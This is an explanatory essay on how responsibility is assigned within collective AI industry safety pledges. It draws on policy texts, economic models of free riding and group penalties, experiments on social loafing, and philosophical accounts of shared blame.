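# Individual accountability within collective industry safety commitments

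## What a collective safety commitment is and who answers for it

A collective safety commitment is a safety promise that several companies make together or in the same words. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made several since 2023, usually at a government's invitation and usually without legal force. The White House announced one set in 2023, the UK and South Korean governments announced another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Indian government presented a third in New Delhi in February 2026. All three concern "frontier" AI, meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

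AI developers are still making collective safety commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits in September 2026. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was then unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

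When a company breaks a promise it made alone, customers, journalists and regulators know whom to ask for an explanation. With a joint promise, someone may be just as clearly responsible for each part, or no one may be, often depending on details of wording that the announcements don't mention.

### Three questions about any joint promise

Who answers for a collective safety commitment depends on who makes it, at what level the result is measured, and who bears the consequences if it fails.

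Who makes the promise in a collective commitment depends on its wording. "Each signatory will test its models before release" gives every signatory its own duty. "The industry will halve the number of serious incidents by 2030" creates a single duty that no particular company holds.

Measurement can also take place at two levels. An assessor can examine each company separately or use group-level assessment, which judges the commitment by the signatories' total or average result without giving a result for each. Suppose that ten companies each promise to repair reported flaws within a month, that each receives the same number of reports, and that the only published figure is an average on-time repair rate of 90%. Every company may have repaired 90% of its flaws on time, or nine may have repaired all of theirs and one none. So even when a commitment sets individual duties, outsiders may be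 unable to tell from a group-level result which companies fulfilled theirs.

The consequences of failure may fall on one named company (a fine, a lost contract, bad press), on all signatories (a new law for the whole industry), or on no signatory, in which case the public bears the harm.

| Kind of joint text | Example | Who promises | Level of measurement | Who bears the consequence of failure |
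|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual duties in shared words | Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Each signatory | Each company | The company's own reputation; no penalty |
| Group target | Invented: "the industry will halve serious incidents by 2030" | The signatories together | The total only | All of them or none |
| Mixture | White House, 2023: eight duties, one of them to share information through a common forum | Each signatory, partly in cooperation with others | No one has the task of measuring | Open |
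| Mixture | New Delhi, 2026: publish statistics on AI use | Each signatory | Each company, or a pooled international effort | Open |

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Sixteen companies joined the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

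*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, contains eight commitments. Companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with help from outside experts. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against thieves and disloyal staff, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do. The last two commitments are to prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination, and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

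As worded, each of these duties falls on the individual company, but it is hard to tell whether a company has met them. For example, almost any large company could probably claim to have met the commitment that "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the text that would settle whether a company had complied. They had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could give each company an individual rating, meaning a score for one named company against criteria that apply to all.

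They also pointed out that the same wording does not suit every signatory. Some of the sixteen mostly do not develop their own models but still promised to protect model weights. A company that shows no evidence of protecting weights may therefore be careless, or it may have few weights to protect.

The White House text includes no reporting date, no inspector and no penalty. It does not list the signatories, whose names appear in separate announcements. Wang and colleagues identify the lack of any monitoring mechanism as a key design flaw. They note that, apart from the duty to report on new models, companies had not agreed to make evidence public, so an outsider cannot distinguish a company that quietly kept its word from one that did nothing. Their own method gives both a zero. The text does present the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended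 to honour them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so the consequences of failure were left to future laws.

The Seoul commitments came closer to something outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the first sixteen signatories. They were all seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere and IBM from the second, and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The UK government's official page (2024), which has the same title, records further additions by February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a total of 20.

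Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company therefore had its own task, with a deadline and a publicly visible result. At least ten of the first sixteen signatories had completed it by March 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

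Signatories undertook to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below these thresholds, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model. The last promise is far stronger than anything in the White House text. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk stays below them. Under the heading of accountability, companies promised internal governance, with assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree, though they should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their adherence.

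It is easy to verify that a company has published a safety framework, but hard to verify that it has done what the framework promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word.

Under both texts, a company's obligations can depend on what its competitors have built, even when it makes the promise entirely in its own name. Where the July 2023 version of the White House commitments mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which it illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under this wording, a signatory did not have to red-team a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, however capable that model was in absolute terms. And if "current" moves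 with time, each advance by a leading company exempts some of its rivals' models. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. The Seoul text returned to an industry-wide comparison by defining a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### New Delhi and the pooling of results

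The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments deal with how people use AI and how well it works in different languages, rather than with dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) nevertheless described them as safety commitments. They matter here because of how companies may deliver the results.

Participants agreed to publish statistics on AI adoption, drawn from anonymised and aggregated usage data, by the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reported that they may publish these "either directly or (where relevant) through contributions to international efforts". Direct publication leaves a record under the company's own name, but the reported wording also allows a company to contribute to an international effort, which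 might name the company or only include its data in a total.

The second New Delhi commitment is to evaluate models in several languages and cultural contexts. Each company may choose the languages, tests and systems. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) described the aim of the whole document as moving companies from broad pledges to measurable outcomes. The publication deadline serves this aim, but letting companies choose their own tests works against it, because nobody can compare figures that measure different things on different systems.

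The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy analysis, names eleven signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary reporting scheme on the OECD's website. The OECD publishes each response in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. For any signatories that do report this way, this would remove most of the doubt about who did what.

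### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the second White House commitment, each company promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, fits this description. When Wang and colleagues did their scoring, using evidence up to the end of 2024, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

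Under the White House text, companies can use such a body to exchange information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up technical working groups. This is useful because the commitments are vague. If six developers agreed on what adequate red-teaming involves, critics would have a standard for judging a seventh.

The White House text gives a forum no power to examine its members or publish their results. A company can meet the duty to "join" through membership alone, and it is much harder for outsiders to see whether a company contributes anything than whether it has joined.

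### Why a shared promise might weaken or strengthen its members

Four terms from economics and the study of industry self-regulation describe what can go wrong, or right, from here.

Free riding means benefiting from others' effort while contributing little or nothing, as when a developer reads its rivals' warnings about new ways to break safeguards but never sends one of its own. Adverse selection occurs when a programme attracts members with worse conduct than outsiders, because membership improves their image. For example, a developer that has recently had model weights stolen has more reason to sign than one with a clean record, because it gains more from a place on a White House list. Collective reputation is the standing outsiders give a whole industry because they cannot tell its members apart, as when one company's chatbot harms a user and people stop trusting all chatbots. Attribution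 means establishing which company did, or failed to do, what. A small example is the White House text's provision that a watermark on an AI-generated image should carry an identifier of the service or model that made it, which lets an investigator trace a fake to one company.

People who study these commitments disagree about what to expect from them. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford's essay from the Paris summit of February 2025, sets out both the hopeful view and the opposing one. On the hopeful view, shared pledges improve practices at the companies that lag behind. One company's internal policy becomes a joint pledge, the pledge becomes ordinary practice, and lawmakers eventually write the practice into law, as happened with safety standards in aviation. Courts can speed this up. Judges consider what comparable companies normally do when deciding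 whether a company was negligent, so a practice that most developers follow can count against one that does not. Companies also feel pressure when they know they are being watched, although Wildeford adds that this works only if governments and the public really are watching.

The pessimistic view starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement that all would be better off keeping. If every developer takes care, all of them benefit from public trust and lower risk. But a developer that cuts corners while the others take care moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on the rest to follow. This pressure exists without any joint pledge, but a pledge may also shield the company that cuts corners from scrutiny, because it stays on the list of signatories. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a public commitment can create the illusion of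 significant action by a company that has changed nothing.

A company may drop a safety commitment even when everyone can see that it alone is responsible for it. In 2018, Google made its own promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation.

If shared pledges let members escape individual scrutiny, members should do no better after joining than similar companies outside the group, and should do worst where only a group total is published. If pledges improve the weakest members, those members should move towards the leaders after they join, even without an outside inspector. Comparing members with non-members is not enough to show which prediction is right. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, which could mean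 that membership improves conduct, or that the companies already doing the most were the ones that joined.

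## Why group-level assessment can reduce each member's effort

A short calculation leads to the prediction that members of a shared pledge do worst where outsiders see only a group total. Suppose n companies have signed a safety commitment and each chooses a level of effort, e. Effort costs a company e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, as when a developer has fixed the easy flaws in a model and has only the hard ones left. Every unit of effort, whichever company makes it, brings the industry a benefit worth b, perhaps in customers' trust or avoided regulation.

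If assessors examined each company separately, and each company received the full benefit of its own effort e, a company would earn be − e²/2. It would add effort until the next unit cost as much as it brought in, at e = b. This is also the efficient level, which gives the companies the largest combined gain.

Under group-level assessment, each unit of a company's effort produces a benefit b, which all n companies share equally. The company bears the full cost of its effort but receives only b/n per unit. If the marginal cost of effort equals the effort level e, the company stops at e = b/n. With b = 4 and ten companies, each chooses 0.4, although the efficient level is 4.

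No company in this example is careless or dishonest, and all of them would prefer the efficient outcome, in which all ten choose an effort of 4 and each earns 8, to the 1.52 each earns when all choose 0.4. But a company that moved from 0.4 to 4 on its own would spend an extra 7.92 and get back 1.44, while the other nine would receive 12.96 between them without increasing their own effort.

Now suppose that a share w of the reward depends on each company's own measured effort, and the companies still split the rest. Each company then chooses an effort of b[w + (1 − w)/n]. With b = 4, w = 0.5 and ten companies, that effort is 4 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 2.2, more than five times the effort under pure group-level assessment.

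| Share of the reward tied to a company's own effort (w) | Effort with 2 companies | With 10 companies | With 20 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Group size matters a great deal in the top row but very little once half of the reward is individual. The formula assumes that the rating measures real effort, and companies will produce more paperwork if that is mostly what the rating measures.

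Dilution does harm where group-level assessment replaces scrutiny that individual companies would otherwise have faced. The calculation compares a shared reward with an individual one, but many companies have neither. If customers cannot see how safe any developer is, a developer may get no credit for safety work it does alone, and a shared reward would raise its effort from 0 to 0.4.

Effort also does not necessarily fall as more companies join, because public trust may benefit every company in full instead of being a fixed sum that they divide. If each company gains 4 from every unit of anyone's effort, each chooses an effort level of 4 however many companies there are. But the efficient level for a group of ten is 40, so each company still chooses only one tenth of the efficient level.

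### Why dividing the reward differently does not help

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that free riding can't be solved just by changing how the full reward is divided among a team's members. Because the shares must add up to the total, no such rule can cut everyone's share sharply when the total drops slightly. "Moral hazard" is the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the loss.

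*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, states Holmstrom's theorem and fills gaps in its proof. The theorem applies to a team of at least two members in which more effort by any member raises the team's output. Only the total output is visible, and the members divide all of it among themselves. No rule for dividing the output can then make the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, in which no member can gain by changing its own effort alone.

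To see why, suppose all ten companies choose the efficient effort of 4, and one then slacks a little, so that the total benefit falls by 1. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it brings in, so the slacker saves about 1. To deter it, the rule must cut its reward by at least 1. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut every company's reward by that amount, or 10 in all. The total benefit has fallen by only 1, and the companies have to divide everything that remains, so their combined rewards cannot fall by 10.

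The solution is to stop dividing the whole benefit among the members. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus only if the group reaches its target. The ten companies need a total effort of 40, worth 160, and each spends 8 on its part. A bonus of 10 each is then enough, because a company that slacks loses 10 to save at most 8. The bonuses add up to 100, and the remaining 60 must go to someone outside the group, who keeps everything if the group misses its target.

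Holmstrom concluded that businesses with a partly separate owner have an advantage over partnerships, whose members split the output among themselves. An industry body run by AI companies is more like a partnership. If its members miss a shared target, they still enjoy whatever public trust the industry has left, and none of them has a reason to give it up. A government can act as the outsider. In *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, a review of the economic literature, Segerson (2022) gives the example of a regulator that threatens an entire industry with costly rules unless its collective performance improves.

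Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. He proposed a harsher alternative, a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one after a bad result. AI companies seem unlikely to agree to such a contract voluntarily.

### Penalties on the whole group

A penalty works the same way as a lost bonus. Suppose a government charges each of the ten companies 10 if their total effort falls below 40. If a company expects the other nine to choose 4 each, it will also choose 4, since that costs 8 and saves it 10. But if it expects the others to do nothing, it would have to supply all 40 units itself, at a cost of 800, to avoid a penalty of 10, so it will also do nothing. All ten companies making no effort is therefore a second equilibrium.

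The good equilibrium is also fragile. An effort of about 4.47 costs 10, the same as the penalty, so no company will do more than that to avoid being penalised. Each will therefore contribute only if it expects the other nine to supply at least 35.53 of their planned 36 units. A rumour that one rival has cut its safety team could lead the rest to give up.

Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, found a similar pair of outcomes in a model of farmers whose land pollutes the same body of water. The regulator cannot easily see what each farm releases, so it first lets the farmers try to meet a target voluntarily. If they fail, it taxes every farmer on total pollution above a cutoff. When the cutoff equals the target, the farmers may meet the target at the lowest possible cost and without free riding, but doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Lowering the cutoff raises the tax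 bill after a failure, which makes voluntary success more likely but gives farmers more room to free ride. Whether meeting the target at the lowest cost is the only equilibrium depends on the design of the tax and on whether the regulator can apply it retroactively (see also the published version, Segerson and Wu 2006).

A heavier penalty can encourage free riding because it makes some members willing to do other members' work. With a penalty of 10, nine of the ten companies could cover the whole target by choosing 4.44 each, at a cost of 9.88 per company, while the tenth did nothing. With a penalty of 60, four companies could cover it by choosing 10 each, at a cost of 50 per company, while six did nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria because no contributor can cut back without triggering the penalty, and no free rider has a reason to start contributing. The second outcome costs 200 in total,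 compared with 80 if all ten shared the work equally.

Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found a comparable result for whole industries that face a tax on emissions if they miss a common target. Enough firms take part for the industry to meet the target, although others free ride. This result is a serious objection to the simple dilution story, which predicts that the group will fall far short. If the public cares only about the total, as with the amount of a pollutant in a lake, it may not matter much which firms reduce their pollution.

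With AI, it often matters whether every developer is careful. If any one of ten developers can release a model that causes a disaster, four very careful developers do not make up for six careless ones. A group total would still show a success, and the six would share the credit.

One type of group penalty removes the "nobody tries" outcome. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every suspected polluter in proportion to the whole group's excess pollution. Under this scheme, each of the ten companies would pay 4 for every unit by which total effort falls short of 40, and receive a credit of 4 for every unit above it. Whatever the others do, a company that reduces its effort by one unit loses 4, so it chooses an effort of 4.

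But one missing unit costs the industry 40, even though that unit causes only 4 worth of harm. Segerson warned that the credits could also far exceed the benefits, since each polluter is in a sense paid for the entire improvement. The authority also needs to estimate each polluter's costs, the damage, and how each polluter's efforts affect the total. And because weather affects pollution, a farmer may owe money for a bad result that nobody on the farm caused. Under such a scheme, an AI company with no incidents of its own could still have to pay for its rivals' incidents.

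### Reputation as a shared reward

A collective reputation is also a shared reward that no government has to design. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) modelled a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations, which outsiders see only imperfectly. He explained the mechanism in a 1993 working paper, using corruption as the main example.

In each period, a customer meets a supplier from the group and decides whether to trust it with a valuable task or give it a less valuable one on which cheating does less damage. Some suppliers never cheat and some always do. The rest are opportunists, who weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the trust they may lose later. The customer does not always discover a supplier's past cheating, so it also considers how the group as a whole behaves.

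The same group can settle into either of two outcomes. If most opportunists are honest, customers trust any supplier without a known bad record, so opportunists have a reason to protect their clean records. If opportunists usually cheat, customers distrust even suppliers that look clean, because many of those suppliers have cheated without being caught. Opportunists then gain nothing from a clean record and have no reason to keep one.

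In the simplest version of the model, suppliers stay honest only if the gain from cheating is less than the chance of exposure times the extra value of being trusted in the next period. Suppose trust is worth 10 more per period, a supplier values next period's income at 90% of today's, and cheating brings in 2. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is above 2/9, or about 22%. If customers are less likely than that to find out that an individual supplier cheated, even a well-regarded group cannot keep its opportunists honest.

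Tirole also showed how one bad period can do lasting damage. Suppose that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist does it. Their records are tainted, and they have little to lose by continuing. New suppliers arrive with clean records, but customers cannot tell them from older suppliers that have escaped detection. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty is not worthwhile for the newcomers. They cheat too, which gives customers reason to suspect the suppliers who arrive after them. A crackdown that lasts only one period may have no lasting effect. Tirole presented this as an example, and did not claim that reputations always fall more easily than they recover.

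For shared AI pledges, the most useful part of the model is how it treats outsiders' information about individual members. No member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation if outsiders knew nothing about individual members, while with complete information the group's reputation would not affect how outsiders treated anyone. Between these extremes, better information about a company gives it more to gain from behaving well and makes its treatment depend less on its rivals' reputation.

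The public does not need information about each member if the group has it and can act on it. Tirole considers a manufacturer whose customers know only the average quality of its products. Its workers still have a reason to do good work because the firm can identify and dismiss those who don't. He extends this to any group that chooses its members and can freely exclude them. An industry association could therefore protect its collective reputation by examining members and expelling the worst, but the White House text gave the companies' forum no power to examine anyone.

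### Repeated dealings, peer pressure and weak links

The calculation with ten companies covers a single round, whereas real companies meet repeatedly. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) names repeated play as one of two simple solutions that economists already know, the other being outside rewards and penalties. Suppose the ten companies agree to choose 4 each in every round, and to drop to 0.4 permanently if anyone breaks the agreement. A company that slacks gains 6.48 in the first round, because it saves 7.92 in costs and loses 1.44 in benefits. In every later round it earns 1.52 instead of 8, a loss of 6.48. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if a company values next round's profit at least half as much as this round's.

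On these assumptions, the companies can reach the efficient level without ratings, a regulator, or knowing who slacked, because a drop in the total is enough to trigger the punishment. But they must measure the total accurately. If incidents also depend on luck, one unlucky year could end the agreement even though everyone kept to it. The companies must also expect more rounds. A developer that believes the first company to reach some capability will take the whole market has little reason to worry about what its rivals do afterwards.

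Group-level assessment can even give members a reason to watch each other. Arya, Fellingham and Glover, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, showed that weak formal incentives may be enough when a team repeats a task, because members put pressure on one another. In one of their examples, it is best to base each manager's pay on both managers' performance, even though separate measures are available, because this gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish poor work. So purely individual ratings aren't always best, at least where members can see more than the assessor can. AI developers may sometimes be in this position, since they have engineers who understand what a rival's published test results leave out.

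The effect of group assessment also depends on how individual efforts combine. The dilution formula adds them up, but Segerson's 2022 review describes other possibilities, including "weakest-link" goods, where the worst contribution determines everyone's result. Protecting dangerous model weights may be partly like this, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

Suppose that the ten companies each receive 4 for every unit of the lowest effort in the group. If the other nine choose an effort of 4, the tenth does too, because any cut in its effort would lower the group's minimum by the same amount. The efficient outcome is then an equilibrium even without an outside penalty. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes that extra effort by any single member always raises the total. But if one company chooses 1, the others gain nothing by choosing more than 1. Each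 company therefore needs confidence in the weakest member, which it cannot get from a group average.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development with voluntary promises and punishment for breaking them. Simulated developers meet in pairs and race for a prize. In the main example, a race takes about 100 rounds and the prize is worth 10,000. Taking precautions reduces a developer's payoff by 1 per round. Ignoring them avoids that loss and lets the developer move 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained.

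At this speed, the formulas imply that the pair does best by taking precautions if the probability of disaster is above one third, but individual developers do not reliably take them until it is above about 78%. Between these values, what is good for each developer conflicts with what is good for both.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other, before a race, to act safely. A developer could refuse, and nobody would punish it for taking risks. It could also promise and keep its word, or promise and cheat. Some of those that kept their word also punished cheats by slowing them down, though this also slowed the punishers. In a population of 100, developers tended to copy whichever strategy had earned more.

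In the lower part of the conflict range, the most common strategy was to promise, act safely with partners that had also promised, and punish those that cheated. In the upper part, developers mostly took precautions without promising anything. Some cheats survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender. An outside institution that punished broken promises produced similar results. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary rules need enforcement by peers or an institution to work.

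They also compared this arrangement with one that punished all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had made a promise. When the risk was low, this broader punishment suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off. When the risk was high enough to create a conflict and punishment was relatively inefficient, voluntary promises with sanctions led to less unsafe conduct than punishment alone. "Better off" covers only the developers' own outcomes, because a disaster in the model wipes out the reckless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. If the model included harm to the public, the range in which taking risks looks acceptable would presumably shrink.

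The model supports shared pledges only where attribution is already solved. Each developer deals with one partner and can find out whether that partner cheated, and punishment falls on the cheat alone. In an earlier version of the race with more than two participants, the range in which developers chose safety unprompted disappeared as their number grew. The successful strategy also takes precautions only if the other side has promised to do the same, a kind of condition that some AI companies have written into their policies.

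### What happened in experiments

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people's tendency to try less hard when working in a group than when working alone. In *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing*, Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) asked people to cheer as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. People were quieter in groups when they thought the experimenters could measure their individual noise only when they cheered alone. The difference disappeared when they believed the experimenters could also identify their noise in the group. In a second experiment, people who thought nobody could ever identify their noise made little effort even when alone.

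That last result separates the effect of anonymity from the effect of being in a group. People worked hard only when someone could tell what they had contributed, whether they were in a group or alone.

Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found an average reduction in effort of 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The size of the reduction depended on whether anyone could evaluate a person's contribution, how meaningful the task was and how well people expected their co-workers to perform. Loafing is therefore common but not inevitable, and it may be weaker among a developer's safety staff, who presumably find their work more meaningful than participants find laboratory tasks such as cheering.

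Experiments on group penalties are closer to the economic models. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four schemes that reward or penalise members according to the group's total. Some followed Holmstrom's all-or-nothing approach and had several equilibria, while others followed Segerson's proposal and had only one. An earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that groups need either costly monitoring or competition between teams. Spraggon found that a well-designed group scheme could largely solve the moral hazard problem at the level of the group's total, even when the result was partly random and when participants had experience of the task.

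None of the four schemes ensured that every individual complied. Some participants who made the socially best choice still paid heavy fines because of what others did. The models with free riders produce the same pattern, and a regulator looking only at the total would have missed it.

In a separate analysis of individual decisions, Spraggon (2002) classed 66.7% of participants as maximising their own payoff, 27.8% as following some other preference and 5.6% as choosing at random. On average, participants took time to reach the choice predicted by self-interest. Where another choice stood out as obvious, they tended to start there and move towards the self-interested one later. An experiment that ends after a few rounds may therefore make a group scheme look better or worse than it would eventually prove.

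The schemes worked less well when group members differed. Spraggon (2003), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that they could also bring groups of unlike members to the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. AI companies differ much more than laboratory participants do, and a fine that a large cloud provider would barely notice could ruin a start-up.

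In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006) found that fixed fines became more efficient when group members could communicate. This makes sense if the main danger is that everyone expects the others to give up, because members can reassure each other. Under taxes and subsidies that varied with the group's total, however, communication led to overcompliance.

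Suppose each of the ten companies receives 4 for every unit of anyone's effort. One unit then brings the group 40, although it is worth only 4 to the industry. Companies acting separately choose 4 units each, but companies that coordinate would do best by choosing 40 each and collecting the subsidies. Too much effort is a problem even when the goal is safety, because somebody has to pay for it and the companies might spend the money on whatever raises the official total.

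### From individuals to companies

The incentive to free ride probably carries over to companies better than the psychology does. A company cannot feel lost in a crowd, but its managers can work out that it would bear the full cost of a safety project and get a tenth of the benefit, and the investors they answer to may ask about that. The psychological findings apply more directly to staff inside a company, who may loaf if a joint pledge leads to a task that no particular team owns. This is one reason the Seoul text's promise of assigned roles is useful.

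If companies receive the shared benefit in proportion to their market share, larger companies make more of the effort. In the running example, a company with half of the market chooses 2 instead of 0.4. If the other nine divide the rest of the market equally, each chooses about 0.22. The total is still 4, but half of it now comes from one company. A market leader may therefore do a good deal of safety work under a weak collective pledge for purely commercial reasons, and its record is weak evidence of what the smaller signatories are doing.

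Unlike participants in an experiment, companies can leave a voluntary pledge when a penalty would hurt them more than leaving. They also face competitive pressure to cut corners, which the simple team model leaves out. But they can talk regularly through an industry body, and the results of Vossler and colleagues suggest that this could help them meet a shared target if missing it carried a credible fixed penalty.

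Another difference is how the group's result is measured. As Segerson's review explains, the usual argument for group penalties on polluters is that monitoring individual contributions can be difficult or very expensive. A regulator can measure pollution in a river more easily than the runoff from each farm. But for much of what AI companies have promised, such as repairing flaws or completing safety tests, nobody can measure the industry's total without first collecting a figure from each company. There are exceptions, such as the spread of AI-generated fakes that nobody can trace to a model. Where the total is only a sum of company reports, though, whoever adds them up already has the individual figures and could publish those too.

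## Who is to blame when a shared pledge fails

A company that does less safety work because it receives only a tenth of the benefit can still be fully at fault. The dilution formula predicts what companies in a group will do, but whether outsiders may fairly blame them for it is a moral question.

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of holding any official morally responsible for a government policy when so many contribute to it in so many ways. A joint pledge by AI developers raises this problem both among the companies and within each one, since executives, engineers and lawyers all contribute to what a company does. Customers and regulators usually treat each company as a single party, but that still leaves the question of which companies are at fault.

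### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

There may sometimes be no one to blame. Braham and van Hees introduced the term "responsibility void" in 2011 and use it in *Voids or Fragmentation* for an outcome that several people produce together but for which none of them is responsible.

On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if three conditions hold: the person was able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, the person's conduct helped cause the outcome, and the person had a reasonable alternative that made such a contribution less likely. A sleepwalker who makes a mess does not meet the first condition, and a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death does not meet the third.

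Companies that sign safety pledges plan and act deliberately, so the dispute is usually about causation and alternatives.

### Ten companies and a target of seven

Suppose ten companies pledge that at least seven of them will adopt a safeguard, and only four do. Each of the other six can point out that if it had also adopted the safeguard, there would have been only five adopters and the pledge would still have failed.

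The six companies that refused are relying on a but-for test, under which a company caused the failure only if the pledge would have succeeded without that company's refusal. None of the six meets this test, because the pledge would still have failed if one of them had adopted it. But if only four companies had refused, one more adopter would have been enough, and each of the four would have caused the failure. The test is a poor guide to blame because it can clear companies when more of them misbehave.

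Braham and van Hees use a weaker test of causation, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a company's action contributed to an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual events that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action. Any four refusals are enough to make the pledge fail, because they leave at most six adopters. Each of the six refusers belongs to a set of four whose other three refusals would not have been enough on their own. All six therefore contributed to the failure, while the four adopters did not.

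One can also judge each company only by whether it did its share, regardless of the group's result. If every signatory has a duty to adopt the safeguard whatever the others do, a company is at fault as soon as it refuses.

| Companies that refuse | Target of seven met? | Refusers who caused the failure under the but-for test | Refusers who contributed to it under the sufficient-set test | Refusers who failed to do their share |
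|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | No | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | No | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a pledge needs seven of ten companies to adopt a safeguard, and six refuse. None of the six can excuse itself from the duty to do its share by claiming to be one of the three companies that could hold back. A company could hold back only if seven others adopted the safeguard, and only four did.

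Some philosophers think that a contribution too small to change an outcome does not make the contributor responsible for it. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) mentions two, Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong, who deny that people who take a gas-guzzling car out for a Sunday drive are morally responsible for global warming. Even if they are right about the driver, the companies differ because they signed a pledge and invited governments and customers to rely on it.

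### Which excuses remain

A company that contributed to the failure may still have an excuse. If the safeguard would have bankrupted the company, it arguably had no reasonable choice but to refuse to adopt it. Losing some sales to a rival is a much weaker excuse. A company that knew from the start that it could not afford the safeguard could have declined to sign, so it is to blame for making the promise, even if not for breaking it.

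A company that refused to adopt the safeguard has no excuse even if it was certain that the others would make the pledge fail anyway. The third condition requires only that the company could have avoided contributing to the failure, not that it could have controlled the outcome. It could have avoided contributing by adopting the safeguard.

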